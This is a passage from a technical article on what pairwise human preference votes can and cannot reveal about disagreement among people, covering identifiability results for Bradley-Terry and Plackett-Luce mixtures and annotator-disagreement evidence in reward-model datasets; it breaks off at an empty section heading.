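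The penalty also varies between people. The normal model predicts best for people near the overall mean, while the mixture model predicts best near the centre of each group, which is where most people are when the groups are well separated. Under both models, the 95% prediction intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time on average, because the normal model's larger errors came with wider intervals. But when the intervals used one error figure for everyone, coverage could fall below 95% for some people, such as those in the long tail of the skewed population. In real data on the hourly wages of 888 people, switching to a mixture lowered the estimated error by only about 4%.

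### A taste for carrots from one valley

Economists who use mixed logit rarely question the normal assumption. In *A break from the norm?*, Buckell, Wreford and colleagues (2025) reviewed mixed logit studies of health choices and found that 736 of the 746 taste distributions reported in 2022 were normal.

Scarpa, Thiene and Marangon (2007), in *Using flexible taste distributions to value collective reputation for environmentally-friendly production methods*, tested the assumption on 240 carrot buyers in northern Italy. Each made eight or nine hypothetical choices between carrots that differed in price, appearance, packaging, farming method and whether they came from Val di Gresta, an Alpine valley known for organic vegetables. To let the taste distribution depart from normal, they used the density

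$$g(x)=q\big(F(x)\big)\,f(x)$$

where f is the normal density, F is its cumulative distribution and q is a squared polynomial, scaled so that g integrates to 1. If the polynomial's extra coefficients are all zero, q equals 1 and g is normal, so a standard likelihood-ratio test can compare the two. The test did not reject normality for organic or biodynamic farming. For the valley of origin it did, with a p-value below 0.001, and the flexible density had one peak on each side of zero: most buyers liked the origin and a minority disliked it.

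In *Are Preferences for Food Quality Attributes Really Normally Distributed?*, Caputo, Scarpa and colleagues report that the normal model's mean was close to zero and statistically insignificant, with a very large standard deviation. They say this implied that buyers were indifferent to the origin. The standard deviation showed that tastes differed, but a normal curve centred near zero made indifference the most common taste. The flexible model raised the average premium for organic carrots from the valley by €0.44 a kilogram, to €1.92. Growers need different marketing for a product that divides buyers than for one that buyers are indifferent to.

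Flexible distributions have risks too, because their estimated shape can depend on the range of tastes the analyst allows. Caputo and colleagues had to choose this range in advance in their study of beef. In their larger experiment, the estimated distribution of tastes for guaranteed tenderness had two peaks under the narrower, symmetric ranges, but only one, with a long tail, when they extended the range upwards. The two peaks for certified US origin were more stable.

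Changing the shape of the assumed distribution may also leave some outputs almost unchanged. In Buckell and colleagues' data on American smokers, the average value placed on menthol flavour relative to tobacco flavour was −$5.90 under a normal distribution and −$12.78 under a flexible one that fitted better. Yet across all four of their datasets, the assumed distribution barely changed the predicted share of people choosing each product. As with the even split between long and short summaries, quite different distributions of taste can produce nearly the same shares.

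## What people's choices can and cannot reveal about disagreement

A larger sample may eventually separate two distributions of taste that produce nearly the same shares, but no sample can separate two that produce exactly the same shares. A quantity is identifiable from a given kind of data if any two populations that differ in it would produce different data. Because this definition assumes unlimited data, a lack of identifiability limits every estimation method, however flexible the distribution it fits.

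### One anonymous vote per person

Suppose each vote comes from a different user, whom the dataset does not name. For each pair of options, unlimited votes reveal how likely a randomly drawn user is to pick the first one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, identify this set of probabilities as the preference information that comparison data encode, whatever process generated them. For long against short summaries, the probability is the average of σ(x) over users, where x is again a user's reward for long minus short. Two populations can share that average and differ in almost everything else:

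| Population | Users' x | Share of votes for long | Average x | Variance of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.20 for everybody | 55% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Divided | 0.99 for three quarters, −4.60 for one quarter | 55% | −0.40 | 5.9 |

In the divided population, the larger group (75% of people) picks the long summary 73% of the time and the smaller group (25%) picks it 1% of the time, so it gets 55% of the votes overall (0.75 × 0.73 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.55). Long summaries have the higher average reward in the first population and the lower one in the divided population, but we cannot tell from the votes which population produced them.

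The logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends, so making a strong preference stronger barely changes the votes. If the smaller group's x doubled to −9.2, the share of votes for long would fall by only a quarter of a percentage point, while the average x would drop from −0.40 to −1.55.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that turns unlimited anonymous comparisons into one reward per option, there is a population whose average rewards it ranks wrongly. In their theorem, each person always picks the option with the higher reward, so a vote carries no information about strength of preference. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that response noise does not help. Its impossibility result covers every continuous choice model and requires only two options and two types of user. Under Bradley-Terry, a person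 with a weak preference answers less consistently than a person with a strong one, but this inconsistency is visible only when the same person answers more than once.

The variance of x is out of reach too. If m is the average of x and V its variance, a Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(x)]\approx\sigma(m)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(m)\,V$$

so the votes supply one number for two unknowns. At m = 0 the second derivative σ'' is zero and V drops out altogether. Shirali and colleagues wanted to estimate V in order to correct the training of a language model. They prove that no M-estimator, meaning a method that minimises an average loss over the data as maximum likelihood does, can estimate V consistently from anonymous votes.

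Under some assumptions, people's choices do reveal how options rank by average reward. If x is distributed symmetrically around its mean, as in a normal population, a majority chooses the long summary exactly when its average reward is higher. For more than two options, Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a Bradley-Terry learner ranks them correctly if people's deviations from each option's average reward are independent across options and follow the same reasonably behaved distribution. The divided population violates both conditions, but a developer who sees only the 55% cannot know that.

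### Votes that one reward per option can explain

With three or more options, the votes can at least contradict a single Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues show that such a model fits exactly when some positive function h satisfies

$$\frac{P(y\text{ beats }y')}{P(y'\text{ beats }y)}=\frac{h(y)}{h(y')}$$

for every pair that the dataset compares. The odds must therefore multiply along a chain: the odds of long over medium, times the odds of medium over short, must equal the odds of long over short.

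Suppose half the users have rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for long, medium and short summaries, and the other half are indifferent. Long would get 69% of the votes against medium, and so would medium against short. From those two results, a single Bradley-Terry model would predict 83% for long over short, but the true share is 74%, because the indifferent half still splits evenly. We could tell from this mismatch that one set of rewards cannot describe the votes, but not why.

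A perfect fit is weak evidence that users agree. Suppose half the users have rewards of 3, 0 and −3 for the three lengths, and the other half have −3, 0 and 3. Their votes then split evenly on every pair, and a Bradley-Terry model with equal rewards fits them exactly, although no user has equal rewards.

A Bradley-Terry model can also fit well because of how the dataset was built. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it fits whenever the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are statistically independent, as when a developer draws one from a "good" generator and the other from a "bad" one. The fitted reward of a response is then the logarithm of how many times more often the good generator produces it than the bad one does, so the reward describes the generators. Conversely, whenever a Bradley-Terry model fits, some dataset with independent preferred and rejected responses would give the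 same preference probabilities.

Training returns a Bradley-Terry model even when no such model fits the true vote shares. The returned model minimises the average KL divergence from the true vote shares to the fitted ones, with each pair weighted by how often the dataset compares it. Changing how often each pair is compared can therefore change the learned rewards, even with unlimited data and no change in anyone's preferences.

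### Gaussian reward models and the missing unit

A Gaussian reward model returns a mean r and a standard deviation s for each response, but people's choices do not determine the scale of these numbers. The model predicts choices with Thurstone's formula, which gives the same probability, 0.76, for means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 as for means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10. More generally, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* states that all choice probabilities stay the same if a constant is added to every mean, or if every mean and standard deviation is multiplied by the same positive number. Of these two changes, only the first leaves Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged, because that model fixes the size of the noise. A developer therefore cannot interpret a Gaussian reward model's standard deviation of 10 by itself, or compare it with a fixed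 cut-off or with the output of another model.

The paper's remedy is to add two threshold labels, or anchors, for each response. The labels record whether the response's reward reaches a lower threshold τ₁ and a higher threshold τ₂, which might stand for "acceptable" and "good". Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that it does, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which the cumulative normal distribution Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Each threshold gives one equation, r − τ = sz, and the two equations have a single solution:

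$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1$$

Thresholds set a unit and a zero point, which comparisons lack. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 2, and a response reaches the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time, then z₁ is about 1, z₂ is 0, and r and s are both about 2.

The solution assumes that the reward is normally distributed. Suppose half the users give the long summary rewards around 3 and the other half around −3, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group and 3.2 overall. With thresholds at −1 and 1, the probabilities are 51.14% and 48.86%, because hardly anyone falls between the thresholds, and the formula gives a standard deviation of about 35. With thresholds at −4 and 4, it gives about 2.8. A normal population would give the same standard deviation for every pair of thresholds, so a third threshold can reveal the misfit. Two are not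 enough, because a normal distribution can always match them exactly.

Existing preference datasets seldom contain threshold labels, so the paper derives them from the scores of an external reward model or a language-model judge, with thresholds set at quantiles of those scores. An external reward model gives each response only one score, so labels made from it can fix a scale but carry no direct information about how users disagree about that response.

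### Two groups from pairwise votes

A mixture of Bradley-Terry models represents the groups explicitly. Two published results appear to conflict on whether the groups' rewards and sizes can be identified from anonymous votes.

Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, prove a negative one. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings: a person picks a favourite with probability proportional to e^r, sets it aside, picks a favourite from the rest, and so on. Suppose the data contain people's top l₁ choices among all options and their rankings of subsets of up to l₂ options. A mixture of k groups is then not identifiable if

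$$k\ge\frac{l_1+l_2+1}{2}$$

With pairwise votes alone, l₁ is 0 and l₂ is 2, so the right-hand side is 1.5 and even two groups are too many.

The proof uses populations in which every group regards all options but one as equally good. Votes between the equal options split evenly, and the remaining option has the same average probability of winning against each of them. The votes therefore provide only one informative number, which is not enough to determine two groups' rewards and sizes. For example, if the remaining option wins 55% of its votes, two groups of equal size might choose it 80% and 30% of the time, or 70% and 40%.

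*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that pairwise votes over at least five options identify a two-group Bradley-Terry mixture, including the groups' sizes, except on a set of parameter values of measure zero. This property is called generic identifiability. Counting equations suggests why the result needs five options. Four options give six vote shares, but the mixture has seven unknowns: three reward differences for each group and one group size. Five options give ten shares for nine unknowns.

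The proof turns the vote shares into a system of polynomial equations and counts the solutions, since having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution. For one numerical example with five options, algebra software confirmed that the system has exactly two solutions, which are the true mixture and the same mixture with the group labels swapped. A theorem from algebraic geometry extends this result to almost all parameter values, and induction extends it to more than five options.

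The results are both correct and don't conflict, because they use different standards. Zhao and Xia require the votes to identify every possible mixture, while Zhang and colleagues exclude an exceptional set that contains Zhao and Xia's counterexamples. A mixture whose rewards are drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being in that set.

The exceptional set also includes two equal camps with exactly opposite rewards, because they split every vote evenly, as indifferent users do. Real camps will never be exactly opposite, but nearly opposite camps produce nearly even votes, and distinguishing them from mild noise can take an enormous sample. The theorem gives no guarantee about sample size. It also assumes that there are exactly two groups, that everyone within a group has the same rewards, and that all choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Zhang and colleagues leave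 open the case of three or more groups and whether an efficient algorithm exists.

The same assumptions explain why generic identifiability doesn't contradict the impossibility results for average rewards. If the population really consists of two such groups and the dataset covers five or more options, the votes almost always determine both groups' rewards, and therefore the average. Shirali and colleagues prove only that no method succeeds for every population. A developer who fits a two-group mixture is relying on its assumptions for information that the votes alone don't provide.

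### Choosing among three or more options

A single anonymous choice from three options per person can separate populations that pairwise votes cannot. The two mirror-image camps have rewards of 3, 0 and −3 for the three lengths. Together they split evenly on every pair, and so do indifferent users. But when each user picks a favourite from all three, indifferent users choose the medium summary a third of the time, while the camps choose it only about 5% of the time because each member prefers one of the other lengths.

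*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reports a general result of this kind by Chidambaram and colleagues, that pairwise labels are not enough to identify hidden types of user and that learning about them requires feedback on three options. The strength of the guarantee depends on the feedback and on the standard of identifiability. Zhang and colleagues show that people's favourites from sets of three identify almost every two-group mixture over at least four options. Zhao and Xia's inequality still rules out identifying every such mixture, even from full rankings of three, because two groups meet its bound of (0 + 3 + 1)/2 = 2.

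Zhao and Xia prove that rankings of four options identify every two-group Plackett-Luce mixture over four or more options, except for which group gets which label. The same is true of rankings of each person's top three, top-two rankings combined with pairwise votes, and favourites from sets of two, three and four. Favourites can replace rankings because, when an option is removed from a set, the shares of people choosing each remaining option depend on second choices. Suppose the options are a, b, c and d. The probability that a user picks b from b, c and d, minus the probability that the user picks b from all four, is the probability that the user ranks a first and b second. Algorithms that learn a separate reward for each group can use this extra information.

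### Asking the same person again

Repeated answers from each user show more directly how users differ. Let p be a user's probability of choosing the long summary. Two independent answers from that user both favour the long summary with probability p². Pairs of answers from many users therefore reveal the averages of p and p², which give the variance of p across users.

Shirali and colleagues use this to estimate the variance of x, the reward difference itself. Their formula divides the variance of p by the square of the slope of the logistic curve at the average reward difference:

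$$V\approx\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]-(\mathbb{E}[p])^2}{\sigma'(m)^2}$$

The formula works well when users differ little, because the curve is then nearly straight over the range of x. It works poorly when camps are far apart. With camps at +3 and −3, p has a variance of 0.205 and the slope at zero is 0.25, so the formula gives a variance of about 3.3, but the true value is 9. The formula also needs the average difference m, and the method uses its current estimate of m during training.

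Even knowing the variance exactly would not show whether the population has two peaks. With two answers per user, two equal camps at +2 and −2 produce the same results as a normal population with mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 3.4. Three answers per user do not distinguish them either, because both populations are symmetric around 0. Four answers do distinguish them, because about 7% of users in the two camps split their answers two–two, compared with about 11% in the normal population, which has more people near indifference. This difference is modest and depends on the Bradley-Terry formula being right.

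*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) determines how many repeats a learner needs to rank options by average reward. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that choices follow Bradley-Terry with a known sensitivity β to reward differences, but otherwise lets users' rewards vary freely. If a user picks the first option in a pair with probability p, the probability of any pattern of d answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most d. With d answers per user, the data therefore reveal only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d across users, known as the first d moments.

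The reward difference is proportional to log(p/(1 − p)), which is not a polynomial, so for any fixed d, two populations can have the same first d moments but average reward differences of opposite sign. The uniform and divided populations above illustrate this for d = 1. However, bounded rewards keep p away from 0 and 1, and polynomials approximate the logarithm very well in that range, so the largest possible gap between the average reward differences of two populations with the same first d moments shrinks exponentially with d. If Δ is the smallest difference in average reward that the learner must resolve, the number of repeats needed grows in proportion to log(1/Δ).

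The same number is also sufficient. Aiyer and Shao start from the identity

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}$$

The chance that a user's first k answers all favour the long summary is p^k, and the chance that they all favour the short one is (1 − p)^k. A learner with d answers per user can therefore estimate the first d terms without bias, and the remaining terms are small. For β = 1, leaving them out changes the average reward difference by at most about 0.02 with ten answers and 0.0005 with twenty.

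The number of repeats needed depends heavily on the method. A learner could instead estimate each user's reward difference by maximum likelihood, restrict it to the allowed range, and average the estimates. The restriction biases estimates near the ends of the range, and averaging over more users does not remove the bias. The number of repeats this method needs grows at least as fast as 1/Δ². Halving Δ then quadruples that number, whereas for the better methods it only adds a constant. One method uses a random number of answers. In a simulation with five options, it used between 1 and 2.24 answers per user and task on average, but occasionally needed many more.

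The repeated choices must come from the same person, on the same task and between the same two options. Ordinary preference datasets rarely include such repeats. Aiyer and Shao cite a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where visitors vote on chatbots' answers. It has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per user across all subjects. Their theory also assumes that a user's answers are independent given that user's rewards. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will look more decided than they are, which makes the population look more divided.

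### Ties that a forced choice hides

An even vote may also come from people who have no preference but must pick something. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, separate this possibility from lasting disagreement without assuming Bradley-Terry or any other formula for choices. They code a preference for A as +1, a preference for B as −1, and a tie, refusal or inability to compare as 0. Three quantities then describe a question:

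- μ, the average answer across the population
- τ, the variance across people of each person's own average answer, which measures lasting disagreement
- α, the probability of a 0

When the form forces a choice, they assume that a fair coin settles each 0. The share of votes for A is then (1 + μ)/2, which depends on neither τ nor α. Any values of those two that satisfy

$$\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad \tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

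are compatible with the same votes. For an even split, τ and α can both be 0, in which case everybody has a slight but changeable preference that averages out. At the extremes, τ can be 1, with two camps that never waver, or α can be 1, with a population in which nobody prefers either option.

Asking the same people twice identifies τ, which equals the covariance between a person's two answers. It is also twice the difference between the probability that two different people disagree and the probability that one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. In the camps at +3 and −3, two random users disagree 50% of the time and a user contradicts their own earlier answer 9% of the time. The difference is 41 percentage points, so τ is 0.82. A repeat rate, such as the 68.0% found in the three-day study of ten participants, therefore measures disagreement only when compared with the rate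 at which different people agree.

An option to abstain identifies α directly, as the share of people who use it. Repeated answers cannot identify α, and abstentions cannot identify τ, so identifying all three quantities requires both kinds of data. It is generous to assume that people who are torn choose as if by flipping a fair coin. If they tend to pick the longer answer, for instance, forced votes also confound μ with α. Even with repeated answers, a person who always breaks ties in the same direction will appear to have a lasting preference.

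Saravanan and colleagues connect these quantities to what a developer should do. Lasting disagreement may call for personalisation, ties for a further question, and changeable answers for averaging. They simulated the three situations with matching vote shares, and a rule that used only anonymous votes chose the right action about as often as chance. Repeats alone or abstentions alone distinguished some of the cases, but only the two together reliably distinguished all three.

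The formal guarantee is expensive. For a single question whose τ and α lie at least 0.1 from the decision thresholds, 95% confidence requires about 15,000 pairs of repeated answers, 61,000 anonymous votes and 1,000 answers with an abstain option. These bounds are conservative, and the simulations used at most 64 repeated pairs, 64 answers with an abstain option and 512 anonymous votes per question. The need for the different kinds of data remains at any sample size:

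| Data | What unlimited data identify | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| One anonymous pairwise vote per person | The vote share for each pair | Not the average reward difference, its variance or the share of ties |
| The same votes over five or more options | Rewards and sizes of two groups, with rare exceptions | Exactly two Bradley-Terry groups; fails for mirror-image camps |
| Two threshold labels per response | Mean and standard deviation of its reward | Normal distribution of rewards |
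| Rankings of four options | Rewards and sizes of any two distinct groups | Plackett-Luce choices in each group |
| Two answers per person to the same question | Variance of choice probabilities across people | Independent answers; two peaks may stay hidden |
| About log(1/Δ) answers per person to the same question | Ranking by average reward | Bounded rewards, known sensitivity, gaps of at least Δ |
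| Votes with an abstain option | Average direction and share of ties | People abstain when they have no preference |

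## How often human judgments split into separate groups

Most datasets of human feedback lack the repeated answers and abstentions needed to distinguish lasting disagreement from noise. But some have several raters per item, and researchers have searched those ratings for separate groups.

### Fifty ratings for each sentence pair

An early test comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 500 sentence pairs from five existing datasets and asked 50 people about each. Raters moved a slider from −50 (the second sentence is definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). After Pavlick and Kwiatkowski removed outlying raters and unusable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each. Because people use sliders differently, they also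 rescaled each person's ratings to a common mean and spread.

They reasoned that if disagreement were only noise around one true answer, the ratings of a pair should follow a single normal distribution. For each pair, they held out 10 ratings and fitted both a single normal distribution and a mixture model to the rest. The mixture could use as many components as the data supported, including just one. They then compared how probable each model made the held-out ratings, averaging over 10 random splits.

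On most pairs, the two models predicted judgments equally well, which suggests a consensus around one answer. Where they differed, the mixture nearly always predicted better. On 20% of pairs, the mixture had a second component with a weight above 0.2, and a third was rarely necessary. In one of the split pairs, the answer depended on whether swatting something has to be forceful.

Missing context did not explain the splits. In a second experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed raters single words, whole sentences or full paragraphs. The variance of the ratings rose with context, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. The mixture's advantage on held-out ratings also rose, from 0.11 to 0.21 to 0.22. Fatigue could account for the extra variance, but random errors by tired raters should not produce extra peaks.

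The mixture model's better fit shows that some ratings were not normally distributed, but it doesn't establish that they came from two groups. Because a slider has ends, ratings can bunch near one end and form a long tail toward the other. Two normal components can fit such ratings better than one even when the ratings have a single peak. The ratings also concern what a sentence implies, not what people want.

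### Clusters in preference data

Preference datasets have far fewer raters per item. *Diffusion Reward Models* reports how often raters disagree in two such datasets. In HelpSteer2, raters score single responses from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, 43.49% of responses have scores that span at least two points, 28.20% have scores that form separated clusters, and 24.34% have both low and high scores. In MultiPref, raters compare two responses. They take opposite sides on 45.64% of pairs when judging overall quality, but are unanimous on 87.11% when judging harmlessness. The paper presents these figures as evidence that disagreement is often clustered, rather than just small fluctuation around a mean.

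Whether separate groups of judgments are visible in a dataset depends on how many people rated each item. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) started with three raters per item and added two more if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, for an average of 3.41 raters. MultiPref has four annotations per pair, two from experts and two from crowdworkers, according to *ResponseRank* (2025).

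Suppose that every response had the same single-peaked distribution of scores, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the scores 0 to 4. Three raters' scores span less than two points only if they all fall on one score or on two neighbouring ones. The probability of that is

$$2(0.3^3)+2(0.6^3)-\left(0.4^3+2\times0.2^3\right)=0.406$$

where the subtracted terms correct for counting unanimous scores of 1, 2 or 3 twice. The scores would therefore span at least two points 59% of the time, more often than in HelpSteer2. They would also leave a gap, meaning an unused score between two used ones, 40% of the time. The two extra raters sometimes fill the gap, which lowers this figure to about 33%. The chance of seeing both low and high scores depends heavily on the definition: it is 38% if 0 and 1 count as low and 3 and 4 as high, but only 9% if the extremes alone count.

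Responses differ, of course, and raters agree about some of them. Very different collections of responses can reproduce the HelpSteer2 figures under its rule for adding raters, if "separated clusters" means a gap:

| Make-up of the responses | Span of at least two points | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness, observed | 43% | 28% |
| The single-peaked distribution above for every response | 59% | 33% |
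| A flatter single peak (0.175, 0.2, 0.25, 0.2, 0.175) for 58%, unanimity for the rest | 43% | 28% |
| The distribution above for 57%, two camps (0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.4) for 13%, unanimity for the rest | 44% | 28% |

The last two rows fit the data equally well, even though judgments split into separate groups on about one response in eight in one row and on none in the other.

The MultiPref figure has a similar problem. About 26% of its annotations are ties. If every annotator independently chose the better response 59% of the time, a tie 26% of the time and the worse response 15% of the time, four annotators would take opposite sides on 45% of pairs, so noise around a shared preference is enough to produce that much disagreement. The harmlessness figure does rule out the explanation that annotators are careless throughout, because if each of them gave a stray answer just 10% of the time,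 they would be unanimous on only about two-thirds of pairs. But many pairs probably contain nothing harmful, so agreement on those may be weak evidence about harder comparisons.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports an even larger figure. Ratings on a five-point scale varied within 85.3% of its prompt-response pairs, which had an average of 3.1 raters each. With three raters, the single-peaked distribution above would produce some variation 92% of the time.

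A handful of raters can't reliably show how a larger group would split. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) examined inference items on which exactly three of five original annotators had agreed and which 100 new people had since labelled. The original annotators had split three to two on both of the following items, but the larger group split 97 to 3 on one and 45 to 52 on the other, with 3 votes for the remaining label.

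### Cleaning can remove a minority

Dataset builders often treat disagreement as a defect. When a response had five scores, Wang and colleagues kept only the three that agreed most. They also removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others, and dropped about 10% of samples because the remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. They acknowledge that such differences can reflect individual preferences. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) likewise excludes samples with large disagreements from reward-model training, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or annotators had missed something.

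If 60% of people would score a response 4 and the other 40% would score it 0, keeping the three closest of five scores always leaves three identical ones. The item then looks unanimous, with all 4s 68% of the time and all 0s 32% of the time. Removing raters who often disagree with the rest has a similar effect, because members of a minority disagree with most other raters even when they answer carefully. The HelpSteer2 figures in *Diffusion Reward Models* come from a later release that restored the individual annotations.

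### Tests for more than one peak

A common test for multiple peaks is the dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan introduced in 1985. It compares the cumulative distribution of the N observed values, F_N, with every single-peaked cumulative distribution G, and measures the distance to the closest one:

$$\text{Dip}=\min_{G}\,\max_x\,|F_N(x)-G(x)|$$

The test then calculates how often samples of the same size from a uniform distribution have a dip at least this large. It uses the uniform distribution as the reference because that is the single-peaked distribution hardest to tell from a multi-peaked one.

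*Z-Dip* (Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti, 2025) adjusts the dip for sample size, because a dip of a given size means different things in small and large samples. It subtracts the average dip of uniform samples of the same size, then divides by the standard deviation of those dips. The score stays near zero for single-peaked data and grows with the square root of the sample size for data with more than one peak. In very large samples even a trivial bump becomes statistically significant, so the paper also proposes testing smaller subsamples. With three ratings, the test is useless because the dip is always one-sixth unless all three are equal. With many raters using a rating scale, the test wrongly counts the separate scores as peaks.

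*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) uses a measure designed for rating scales, the normalised distance from unimodality. If a distribution has a single peak, the frequencies never rise as one moves outwards from the most common score in either direction. The measure is the largest outwards rise from one score to the next, divided by the frequency of the most common score. It is 0 for a single peak and 1 for two equal peaks with an unused score just before the second. It does not correct for small samples, so three people who give scores of 0, 2 and 4 also produce a value of 1.

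Searching many items for striking splits will also turn up some that arose by chance. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) gives the example of a tweet about Donald Trump and April Fools' Day that six people rated for offensiveness on a three-point scale. Three chose the lowest score and three the highest. If all three scores were equally likely, this split would occur 2.7% of the time, so it is suggestive for a tweet picked in advance. But among 10,000 tweets rated this way, chance alone would produce about 270 such splits.

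Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's comparison on held-out ratings guards against overfitting, but it also needs many ratings. When two equal groups have centres three standard deviations apart, their combined distribution has a clear trough, but each held-out rating favours the true mixture over the best single normal curve by only about 0.06 in log-likelihood on average. Ten ratings then give odds of less than 2 to 1 for the mixture, even if both models are fitted perfectly. With centres five standard deviations apart, the average advantage is 0.31 and ten ratings give odds of about 23 to 1. Combining hundreds of items can therefore show that some are split even when each has too few ratings to identify which ones.

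Asking people the same question again tests whether their disagreement lasts. *Diffusion Reward Models* cites agreement rates between annotators of 63% to 73% for three well-known preference datasets. In the three-day study in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people agreed with their own earlier choice 68% of the time. These similar rates are only weak evidence against lasting disagreement. They suggest that people differ from one another hardly more than they differ from themselves, but the studies used different questions, and with only 75 repeats the 68% has a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points. A proper comparison would measure both rates on the same items.

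### Why annotators disagree

Another approach is to read the items and ask what people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues, in *Diverging Preferences*, selected pairs on which annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was strong. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. On 11% and 15% of all pairs, respectively, each response had someone who strongly preferred it. Three of the researchers then labelled the causes of disagreement in 50 new examples from each dataset. An example could have several causes:

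| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes, cause most of the disagreement. However, not every cause implies lasting groups. Someone who dislikes long answers will probably still dislike them next week, but disagreement over an unclear task may not reflect different tastes. For example, when a user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one response was written as a server introducing itself and the other displayed a command prompt. Annotators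 may have read the request differently, and a clarifying question would resolve the disagreement. Disagreement over an error may just mean that one annotator missed it.

The frequencies also depend on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests, which helps explain why refusals matter much more there. With 50 examples per dataset, a share of 20% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The labels reflect how the researchers interpreted each disagreement, not explanations from the annotators.

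People can also pick different responses while finding both acceptable. A person asked when Malaysia became independent could reasonably accept either 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a study in which 20 Malaysian participants judged three responses to each of 107 prompts. Three people judged each response separately as acceptable or not. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority of their judges.

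We can learn little about how opinions are structured from the share of prompts with two or more majority-approved responses. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw, and if they had accepted each one independently at that rate, 80% of prompts would have had at least two such responses. The acceptance rate is more informative because it shows that people often have no objection to the response they would not have picked. Two people can therefore vote differently in a forced choice without having opposed values.

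### Following the same people across items

If lasting groups exist, a person's side on one item should predict their side on another. For example, users in the camps at +3 and −3 who choose between long and short summaries of two different articles would pick the same length both times about 91% of the time, compared with 50% for indifferent users. Because the articles differ, memory of the first answer is less likely to inflate these figures. But a normally distributed population with lasting differences would also make correlated choices, so looking for separate groups requires each person's average over many items.

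*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday chatbot prompts and chose one of four responses to each. For most prompts, one response expressed one pole of a value dimension, such as traditional versus secular values, another expressed the opposite pole, a third was balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default response. The researchers scored choices of the first three as 0, 1 and 0.5 respectively, then averaged each person's scores. People varied widely in every country, but the overall distribution of averages had a single peak near the balanced position.

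This is the best evidence here against assuming that broad value differences divide people into separate camps, though it cannot rule out camps that differ only mildly. Each average is based on roughly seven choices per dimension. Suppose there were two equal camps whose members chose their own pole half the time, the balanced response a quarter of the time, and the opposite pole a quarter of the time. Their averages would centre on 0.375 and 0.625, with a standard deviation of about 0.16 within each camp, which is too close together to show two peaks. Averaging over prompts can also hide a sharp split on a single issue.

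The same team's Community Alignment dataset allows closer tests. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators with known identities, who made a median of 67 comparisons each. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers can therefore study how people divide on one prompt and check whether the same groups form on others. PRISM, an earlier dataset with 1,500 identified annotators, has only one annotator per prompt.

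The amount of disagreement in a dataset also depends on the responses it offers annotators. When the team sampled four responses independently from a language model, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of sets, averaged across the models they tested. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. Annotators who compare four similar responses may seem to agree only because the set omits the response some of them would have chosen.

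## Reward models that predict a distribution of scores

Few responses will have enough raters to show directly how opinion about them splits. Several reward models instead estimate the spread by generalising from judgments of similar responses. The last part of the network, called the head, outputs a distribution rather than the usual single score. This distribution may be represented by a mean and variance, probabilities for fixed categories, a list of quantiles, or random samples.

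### A mean and a variance

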